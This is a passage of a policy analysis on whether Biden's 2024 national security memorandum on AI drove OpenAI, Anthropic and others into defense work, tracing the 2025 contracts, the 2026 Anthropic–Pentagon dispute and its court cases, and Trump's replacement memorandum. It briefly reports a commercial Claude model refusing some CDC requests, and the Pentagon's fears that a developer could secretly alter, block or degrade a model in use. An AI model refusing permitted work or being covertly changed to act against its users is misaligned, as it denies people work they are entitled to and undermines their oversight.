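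The same motive could have applied to OpenAI, and it fits Anduril, which was such a company. It can't explain Meta's announcement, which came the day before the election, unless Meta was preparing for either result. Anthropic and Palantir announced their deal two days after the election, when the technical work was already complete.

The election also tests the permission explanation. According to Allen, Trump's campaign platform had promised to revoke the executive order that called for the memorandum. From November 6, nobody at OpenAI could be confident that the AI Framework would last. If OpenAI had been relying on the Framework's limits, it should have become more cautious. Instead it took on work closer to combat than anything it had described on October 24.

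OpenAI's executives may have expected the memorandum to survive the change of administration. A memorandum doesn't lapse when a president leaves, Trump had not specifically promised to withdraw this one, and Buchanan predicted in December that there would be "far more continuity than not continuity" in AI policy. But the executives couldn't have been sure that the safeguards would last. If OpenAI had really needed them, it would probably have written similar ones into its agreement with Anduril, or at least waited until the new administration had declared its intentions.

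### Better models and the contractors' channels

Improvements in the models help explain why the deals came in 2024 and not several years earlier. The older systems that the Pentagon used were mostly built for one task, such as finding objects in drone video. A general-purpose model could both summarize reports and help with maintenance records. Biden acknowledged that many functions might move from separate, custom-built tools to shared systems of this kind. Because the models were general-purpose, developers could sell the military nearly the same product they were selling to everyone else.

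That made military work easier to take on. It also made old bans on "military" use harder to apply, because they covered translation and payroll questions as well as targeting.

But agencies couldn't use a model just because it was good. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that, a year after NSM-25, the United States still had little ability to use the most powerful models for a wide range of important defense needs. The paper attributes this mainly to a lack of computing infrastructure, and also to slow policy and procurement. Buchanan similarly told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that if he were still in government, he would be pushing defense and intelligence agencies to build the newest models into their work much faster, including on classified networks.

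These accounts make it less likely that the memorandum quickly produced demand. Agencies that still had trouble using frontier models in late 2025, despite better models and a presidential order, are unlikely to have transformed their buying within two weeks of that order in October 2024.

Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft already had the secure computing and approvals that most agencies and developers lacked, which helps explain why these contractors mattered so much. A company could use their classified channels to start defense work without waiting for the government to fix the problems that Biden had told it to study, but those channels don't explain why Anthropic or OpenAI wanted the work.

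### Developers outside the memorandum's reach

Mistral, the French maker of language models, wasn't subject to American policy, but it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defense company, in February 2025. Biden had given no instructions to the French or German governments, which were the two companies' natural customers. Their partnership closely resembled OpenAI's with Anduril, which suggests that broader causes than the memorandum were involved.

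Chatham House describes other causes in Europe, where governments were pushing for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and rising defense budgets attracted newer suppliers, including Helsing and the Finnish satellite company ICEYE. Anduril is a similar newer supplier in the United States. Helsing could expect European armies to buy more regardless of the American memorandum.

The comparison has problems, though. The Mistral deal came more than three months after NSM-25, so Mistral may have been following its American rivals. If the memorandum moved them, it would then have moved Mistral indirectly. It could also have affected Mistral directly, because Hays found in November 2024 that parts of the US military were testing its models. European governments also had their own reasons to rearm, because there was a war on the continent and the new American president's support was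 uncertain. A developer with no American customers that had turned to defense before October 2024 would be a much better test.

The American companies' own interest in foreign governments is stronger evidence that the memorandum wasn't the only cause. Meta's exception covered four allied countries, and OpenAI wrote on October 24 about supporting security work in allied countries as well as at home. Biden encouraged cooperation with allies, but he couldn't order their agencies to adopt AI or bind them to the AI Framework. Companies responding only to new American demand or safeguards had no need to include allied governments.

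### Was the government persuading the companies?

The argument that NSM-25 moved the companies depends on who was trying to convince whom. In the standard theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, security is a status that people create by argument rather than an objective condition, as *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarizes it.

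*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, explains that the audience that has to accept the argument can be the public, lawmakers or other relevant stakeholders. AI developers could be such stakeholders. On that reading, Biden and Sullivan made the security argument, the companies accepted it, and defense work followed.

Some of the evidence is consistent with the memorandum having moved the companies. AI companies were among its likely audiences, and OpenAI endorsed it within a day. The officials who worked on it also had large ambitions. Some of them told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired the memorandum. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, which in 1950 recommended a massive buildup of nuclear and conventional arms.

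But Biden recommended nothing comparable and asked the companies for very little. OpenAI could agree that AI was vital to national security without giving anything up. Acceptance means more when the audience has to put up with something it would normally resist, such as compulsory testing or government control over releases, and nobody was asking developers to do that in October 2024. Sullivan's starkest public warning also came too late to explain the deals. In January 2025, with three days left in office, he called Axios to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, and stressed that private companies were developing it (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

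The companies were also making the security argument themselves. Altman had aligned OpenAI with the United States and its allies in May 2024, five months before the memorandum. In spring 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the developers argued the case at length. Anthropic (2025) predicted that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026, with "tremendous" effects on the economy and national security, and urged the government to prepare ambitious policies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI and Google making similar national security arguments and finds that the industry had thoroughly adopted this way of talking about AI.

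*Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects that the security argument makes AI rules look like a danger to the nation, which helps companies that don't want those rules. That fairly describes one use of the argument. But Albergotti reported that Anthropic was lobbying at about the same time against a federal bill to stop states from regulating AI, and the company also wanted strict controls on chip exports. Developers were using the same security argument to ask for different things, which suggests that they weren't just repeating what the White House had told them.

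Another limit of securitization theory is that it explains why AI got onto the security agenda much better than it explains what institutions then do about it, as *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* points out. The paper explains their response using institutional logics, the habits and rules by which organizations normally work. The three deals followed commercial habits closely. The developers found partners with security clearances, reused existing products, and published press releases.

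Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that an issue can also become a security matter when people start treating it as a threat in practice. By that definition, the companies' work with DARPA, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department had begun to make AI a security matter before Biden signed the memorandum. Officials and developers were probably persuading each other, drawing on research that came largely from the developers and on a fear of China that both already had.

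By the end of 2025, it was hard to tell government and company speakers apart. In December, Tarun Chhabra, who had helped run Biden's technology policy, spoke for Anthropic before a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), argued for limiting China's access to advanced chips. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*, he told the senators that the Biden administration had not been "decisive or rapid enough" in protecting the American lead.

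## What continued under the Trump administration in 2025?

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, in which Biden had called for NSM-25. The memorandum itself, which Biden had signed 88 days earlier, stayed in force for another 501 days under Trump, although he blamed earlier administrations for slowing the military's use of AI.

The developers' defense work grew during those months. That growth suggests the work did not depend on Biden's support or his safeguards, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because NSM-25 remained in place throughout 2025.

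### The memorandum's legal position

Trump revoked the executive order as one of dozens of items in Executive Order 14148, according to legal notes that CustomsMobile reprints. Biden had written that NSM-25 "fulfills the directive" in section 4.8 of the revoked order, and he had used the order's definitions in the memorandum. But he issued NSM-25 as a separate presidential directive. According to Justice Department advice from 2000, such a directive normally stays in effect until a president withdraws it, so revoking the order would not by itself have ended NSM-25.

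Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. In section 5, reprinted by Counsel Stack, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review immediately what the government had done under Biden's order. Joshua Geltzer, who had been legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, discussed the review in April 2025 on Just Security's *Trump’s AI Strategy Takes Shape*, a podcast episode. He presumed that it covered NSM-25 and said that people following national security AI were in "wait and see mode." (Geltzer later joined the legal team for Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the government.)

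The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a cybersecurity order, published the week Trump rescinded NSM-25, states that he eliminated Biden's AI policies "immediately upon returning to office." That was true of Executive Order 14110, but he left the memorandum in place until that week.

Trump may simply have been waiting to revoke the memorandum until he had something to replace it. He did this with Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which Biden signed six days before leaving office. Trump kept that order until July 23, 2025, when he revoked it in an order on data center permits.

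Just before the inauguration, Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that a president can informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum, without publishing anything. The fact that NSM-25 remained legally in force therefore doesn't prove that agencies were still following it.

NSM-25's absence from later lists also does not prove that they had stopped. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September report by Congress's auditors, counted 94 AI requirements for federal agencies and did not include NSM-25 among its sources. But the auditors looked for government-wide rules, and NSM-25 covered national security.

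### Which instructions agencies carried out

Shaw counted more than 80 assignments to agencies in NSM-25. He expected Trump to cut the provisions on bias and discrimination first and to continue the work on energy supply and foreign threats. He thought the voluntary testing of models might survive because it placed no duties on companies. He was largely right about testing, the assignment with the clearest public record.

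On November 20, 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute formed a group called TRAINS to coordinate the government's testing of AI models for national security risks. NIST, the institute's parent agency, explicitly tied the group to the memorandum (NSM-25) in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members included the CDAO, the National Security Agency and ten Energy Department laboratories. TRAINS kept growing under Trump and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

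In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on June 3, Lutnick announced a new name for the institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." But he kept its main role as the government's primary point of contact for developers, describing it in almost the same words Biden had used. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations.

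Lutnick narrowed the risks CAISI would study, telling it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Biden's list had also included AI systems acting on their own and, where appropriate, threats to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Lutnick also told CAISI to check rival countries' models for backdoors and other hidden behavior, a task Biden had not given the institute in NSM-25. He didn't mention NSM-25 in the statement, so it is unclear whether his staff carried the old role over from it or wanted a single contact point for their own reasons.

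The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also acted quickly, issuing interim guidance in late November 2024 on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, links the guidance to both NSM-25 and Executive Order 14110.

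The guidance addressed an obstacle to buying commercial models. Developers train them on huge amounts of data, some of it about Americans, and intelligence agencies work under special rules when they collect such information. According to Hunton, the guidance explains that an agency that acquires a model doesn't necessarily acquire its training data, though this depends on the facts. It also defines acquisition as hosting or accessing a model in a way that the general public does not. The guidance could have made later purchases easier, but it came out after Anthropic and Palantir had announced their deal.

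The AI Framework remained formally in force until the White House published NSPM-11, in which Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance." The headline of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, implies that the guardrails were still in place until then. But there seems to be no public account of how agencies applied the AI Framework in 2025. Their own detailed guidance was due on April 22, three months into Trump's term.

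In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's rules for ordinary government uses of AI with two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Geltzer found a lot of continuity in them. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, test systems before using them and take more care with high-impact uses, though the new rules put less emphasis on equity and more on speed. Both memoranda exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. But Biden had instructed officials to keep the AI Framework as consistent as possible with the budget office's rules, including any later versions, so the administration could have updated it along the same lines.

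The working group's purchasing recommendations were due by May 22, 2025, but there is no obvious public sign that it submitted them. Biden had not required the group to publish them, so it may have submitted them privately. Trump evidently thought purchasing still needed fixing a year later, when he gave agencies 120 days to update their buying processes so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

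The government also continued to help companies find land and power for data centers. In early April 2025, the Energy Department asked companies about building them at 16 federal sites. Geltzer noted that the Biden administration had emphasized clean energy in its plans for federal land, while the new request was open to all energy sources.

### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

On December 11, 2024, 48 days after NSM-25 was signed, the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, announced a new office called the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. If NSM-25 raised the Pentagon's demand for frontier models, this office is the best place to look for evidence of it. The Department of Defense's *CDAO and DIU Launch New Effort Focused on Accelerating DOD Adoption* (2024) gives the cell's purpose as speeding up the use of generative AI, including frontier models, throughout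 the department.

The cell had about $100 million to spend. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) lists four parts:

- $40 million in grants to small and nontraditional companies, about 400 of which had sent initial applications;
- $35 million for four pilot projects with frontier models, two for military operations and two for office work;
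- $20 million for computing environments where the department could test new tools, run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle;
- $5 million for tests in an existing series of military exercises.

Officials did not tie any of this to NSM-25 in the release, and Breaking Defense did not report them doing so at the press briefing. Radha Plumb, who ran the CDAO, said the cell would carry out the recommendations of Task Force Lima, the department's study of generative AI. The task force had finished in 12 months instead of the planned 18, which implies it made its recommendations around August 2024. Part of the money also came from the budget for fiscal year 2024, which ended more than three weeks before Biden signed the memorandum.

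Plumb justified the hurry by telling reporters that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster and that this posed a serious risk, according to an official account of the launch published by the Air Force Reserve's 315th Airlift Wing.

NIST officials credited the memorandum for TRAINS in November, when they were acting on it. The CDAO had a seat on TRAINS, so its staff knew about NSM-25. Biden was still president in December, so Plumb could have credited his order for the cell with no obvious downside, but she credited Task Force Lima. She may have wanted to avoid linking a new office to an outgoing president, since she also told reporters that the cell had support from "the incoming team." Still, the cell's origins look older than the memorandum.

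The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell opened a week after OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership, so its money can't explain any of the three deals of late 2024, though it may have helped prepare the next ones. The cell continued under the Trump administration, and its official page, CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, now uses the Department of War's abbreviation.

### The agreements of 2025

Anthropic extended its work with Palantir in April 2025 by joining FedStart, a program that lets other software companies run their products inside Palantir's accredited environment. In June, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers. Agencies were already using the models on Amazon's infrastructure.

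The same month, OpenAI gathered its public-sector work into a program called OpenAI for Government and won its first direct contract with the Defense Department. The Pentagon asked for prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains," the same two areas Task Force Lima had used to sort possible uses. OpenAI described the work more gently in a passage quoted by The Washington Times, mentioning health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and cyber defense.

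On July 14, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's award was apparently the contract from June. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI was also making its products available for the government to buy.

These awards probably did not result from changes to the purchasing rules, though they resemble what Biden had hoped to achieve by making purchases easier. Developers that had reached the military through Palantir, Microsoft or Anduril began dealing with the Pentagon directly within a month of the deadline for the purchasing recommendations. The rules can hardly have changed in that time, because the recommendations were only a first step.

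The department could also get frontier models without new rules. It signed with OpenAI and Anthropic through prototype "other transaction" agreements, which are largely exempt from ordinary purchasing regulations. Decades earlier, Congress had given the Pentagon the power to make such agreements.

The $200 million figures are ceilings on what the department could pay under each agreement. The Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, according to the announcement reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts. This was about one percent of the ceiling. The department may have added more as the work progressed. Breaking Defense noted that the project had a short schedule, with completion expected in July 2026, while many other large technology contracts spread their money over years.

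In October 2025, US Cyber Command hired OpenAI for training on an AI platform. HigherGov (2025) lists the agreement at $3.5 million, all of it obligated. Its total value is much smaller than that of OpenAI's better-known agreement, but it committed more money at once. The four ceilings announced in July add up to $800 million, but that total does not measure what the military spent on frontier models in 2025.

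It is also hard to say what the department got for its money. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not publicly outlined the full range of uses for the companies' models. It instead quoted Anthropic's description, which listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In its March 2026 complaint, where it had reason to stress the point, Anthropic added that Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model.

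The developers brought their own rules into these agreements. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that OpenAI said government customers would have to follow its usage policies. When Anthropic announced its July award, it cited strict usage policies as one reason Claude was suitable for sensitive work, and did not mention NSM-25 or the AI Framework. Both companies seem to have relied on their own terms more than on the government's promises about its conduct. The Pentagon challenged that arrangement in early 2026, when it demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude.

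Later in July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, counts more than 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump also ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The plan came out after the four awards, so it didn't start the agreements, though it may have encouraged agencies to continue.

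In December 2025, the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff could use commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The site offered these tools to most of the department's workforce, a year after Plumb's office had been planning pilots.

### What growth under Trump can show

The argument from continuity is that Trump's officials disliked Biden's safeguards and had no wish to credit his memorandum, yet the developers did more defense work in 2025 than before, so the work must have had causes other than the memorandum.

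OpenAI and Anthropic signed larger agreements after January 20, even though Biden's limits looked less secure than they had after the election. This weakens the permission explanation more than the others. But the limits had not formally ended, and a company's lawyers could still have pointed to them. A developer might also have entered the field only because the limits existed in 2024, and then found it hard to leave.

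NSM-25 was still in force throughout 2025, which is a problem for the demand explanation. Officials still had a presidential instruction to speed up approvals and stay in touch with AI companies. The year therefore shows how the partnerships did without Biden's political support, but not how they would have done without his memorandum.

Even if Trump had rescinded NSM-25 on his first day, its earlier effects could have kept AI developers' defense work growing. Once Claude was running on a secret network, most of the setup work did not have to be repeated. Analysts who had learned to use it would ask for newer versions, and contractors would build more software around it. Anthropic would hire people to serve these customers, and its competitors would notice. Bringing the first deal forward by even a few weeks might have had lasting effects, particularly if it helped one company become the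 standard choice.

But if early customers and approvals led to later ones, the growth of 2025 could have come just as easily from work that began before the memorandum as from anything that happened after October 24, 2024. Anthropic's head of public sector said in July 2025 that the company's first federal deployments were in national security and had begun "more than a year ago," which puts them before July 2024. OpenAI's work with DARPA began even earlier.

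Google and xAI are somewhat better evidence for causes other than the memorandum. Neither was among the developers that announced defense partnerships in the six weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, though Google had helped DARPA in 2023. Both won awards under Trump. They may have been following OpenAI and Anthropic, in which case the memorandum could have influenced them indirectly. A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon wanted several suppliers and the companies found $200 million attractive.

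Pennsylvania's state government also tried ChatGPT, although no president can order a state to adopt AI and NSM-25 had nothing to do with such work. OpenAI reported that state employees in the trial saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. OpenAI also had customers at NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. These examples suggest that public agencies were buying AI because it had become useful, though they are too few to show whether the military was buying faster than everyone else.

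Better evidence could show whether the memorandum didn't matter much or started something lasting. The table lists the evidence to expect under each account.

| Evidence | If the work would have grown anyway | If the memorandum started it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and draft contracts from 2024 | Developers and contractors settled the main terms before October 24 | Talks began or sped up after officials contacted them about NSM-25 |
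| CDAO plans and budget requests | Staff justified the 2025 awards with Task Force Lima's findings and older requests | Staff cited NSM-25 as the reason for new money or new awards |
| Accreditation records | Approvals took about as long as before | Approvals became faster after October 2024, mainly for AI systems |
| Monthly spending and use | Growth continued at its earlier rate, and civilian agencies had similar growth | Growth jumped at national security agencies but not at civilian ones |

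Government files may already contain some of this evidence. Biden told seven departments and offices, including the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to send the president "a detailed accounting" of what they had done under NSM-25. The first reports were due on July 21, 2025, a week after the four awards. It is unclear whether Trump's officials asked for them.

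An agency that has to show compliance will tend to list everything it has done on the subject in such reports, including projects it started long before. The Defense Department could have presented the July awards as a response to Biden's instructions even if its staff had been planning them since Task Force Lima. Budget requests and emails from before October 24 would be more trustworthy, because nobody could have written them to satisfy a memorandum Biden had not yet signed.

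## What do the 2026 Anthropic dispute and the memorandum's replacement show?

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's senior leaders a new AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance." It required them to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. They had 180 days to do so, according to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by Carahsoft, a government software reseller. The deadline therefore fell on July 8.

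Under such a clause, the government may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. The AI Framework's prohibitions still bound the department in January, but Trump withdrew them five months later. A developer that signed would have to rely on the law and on whatever limits the government chose to keep. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the clause's wording highly unusual.

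Anthropic refused to accept it. This refusal can be used to test the permission explanation, which holds that the government's limits on itself had made defense work acceptable to the companies.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

The argument had begun in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI website, and officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

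Anthropic had already loosened its terms a good deal since June 2024. By January 2026, its policy for the department's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. During the talks, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human oversight. Both bans had always been part of the department's version of the policy.

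Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained both objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. The first objection could disappear as models improve, but the second would remain until Congress changed the law. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

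### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses."

He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

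Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

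Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the agreement's central sentence, which lets the department use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes," consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.

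OpenAI also announced three limits, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces. The department could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Two of these are very close to the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

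Anthropic and OpenAI planned to hold the department to their restrictions in different ways. Anthropic relied on its contract. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on the department and could not see directly how staff used Claude. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, and would operate its own safety software, including classifiers that detect forbidden uses. It criticized other labs for relying mainly on usage policies. The criticism was fair in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic might never have learned of a violation.

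But technical controls don't settle what happens when the department wants to do something lawful that OpenAI opposes. The Decoder wrote that the phrase "all lawful purposes" left plenty of room for such cases. It also reported that many users switched to Claude in protest. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater."

OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

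### The government's case

Hegseth mainly argued that the elected government, not AI companies, should decide how the military fights. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress passes, but nobody elects AI company executives. If every supplier could add its own restrictions, commanders would have to consult several private rulebooks before acting. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on.

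The department also doubted that Claude would be available when needed. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. That would be a serious problem for an officer with minutes to respond to an attack.

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive afterward questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the Maduro capture. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the appeals court's opinion. The government could also point to a 2025 incident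 in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The last argument was technical. Nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers, and Anthropic trains every new version, so the department feared that the company could build its own moral and policy judgments into a later version without telling anyone. Refusing updates would help only briefly, because an old model soon falls behind. Hegseth's strategy made the issue more pressing by calling for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release.

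Anthropic answered most of this. It had no way to access, change or shut down a model running on the department's systems, and the department tested each version before using it. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to the use its executive had asked about. The disease-control staff had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with them to fix the problem. Its restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

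The government's argument is a convincing reason to buy from someone else, but a less convincing reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because the technical worry applies to every developer. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. Under its agreement, OpenAI also kept its own software running inside the system, while Anthropic had no equivalent software there. In the government's view, Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted it.

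### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had acted under two laws. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person," and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, may review decisions made under it.

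In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that Trump and Hegseth had punished the company for criticizing them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The department remained free to choose other suppliers.

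The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

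On September 25 the court upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do, and that the company's good intentions were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

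The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two rulings conflict over the department's motive. Lin relied on the officials' words, including Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric," and on the fact that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI.

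On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

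### How NSPM-11 differs from NSM-25

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. The text, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), doesn't mention Anthropic, but several of its provisions deal with questions the dispute raised.

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A working group gets 210 days to recommend changes to the government's common purchasing rules | Agency heads get 120 days to update their own purchasing processes |
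| Safeguards | The AI Framework lists nine prohibited uses and sets minimum practices for high-impact ones | Trump withdraws the AI Framework, bars censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and orders a new policy within 90 days |
| Autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 continues to apply | The secretary of war must update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year |
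| Number of vendors | Companies without experienced contracting teams should be able to compete | Agencies must bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors |
| Company control of a system in use | No rule | No company may be able to block, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval |
| Companies that act against the policy | No penalty | Agencies must end contracts with companies that do so repeatedly, as far as the law allows |

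Biden and Trump had similar goals for speed. Trump shortened the process by giving the job directly to the agencies that do the buying.

The safeguards changed more. Trump replaced Biden's bans on specific practices with three broad bans, and the one on surveillance covers only what is "unauthorized or unlawful." It therefore doesn't address Anthropic's main worry, which was surveillance that the law already permits. Trump also made commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and told officials to keep the new policy as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies. Since those rules resemble Biden's, agencies may end up with many of the same practices.

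Biden's waivers let agencies set aside a safeguard, while Trump's let an agency head put off dropping a company for up to a year if national security required the relationship. An agency that found it couldn't do without Claude could therefore have kept it.

Anthropic could easily comply with the bar on disabling systems if the bar covered only what a company can do to a model already running on the government's computers, since Lin found that Anthropic could do nothing to such a model. But Trump also ruled out any ability to "prevent use of" a system, and an official might say that a contractual ban does that. OpenAI's classifiers raise a similar question. If they can block requests as well as detect them, they give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, unless the government has approved them in advance.

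Termination also applies to subcontractors, including developers that supply the military through a company like Palantir. Trump limited the penalty to firms that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the policy, so a single refusal might not trigger it. But he left agencies to judge what counts.

Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed NSPM-11 for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, found more continuity with NSM-25 than change. He thought the emphasis on human responsibility was right and consistent with Biden's approach, but doubted that people would trust Trump's White House to carry it out. He also asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen,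 formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, saw a bigger change in testing. Biden had relied on a civilian institute and voluntary cooperation, while Trump brought testing inside the security agencies and made assurance a contract term.

Horowitz is right about the aims, which both presidents described in similar terms. The presidents differed much more in what they asked of companies. Biden offered developers help and asked for their cooperation. Trump also offered help, including intelligence on threats and joint security research for "willing" companies, but added a penalty for suppliers that resist.

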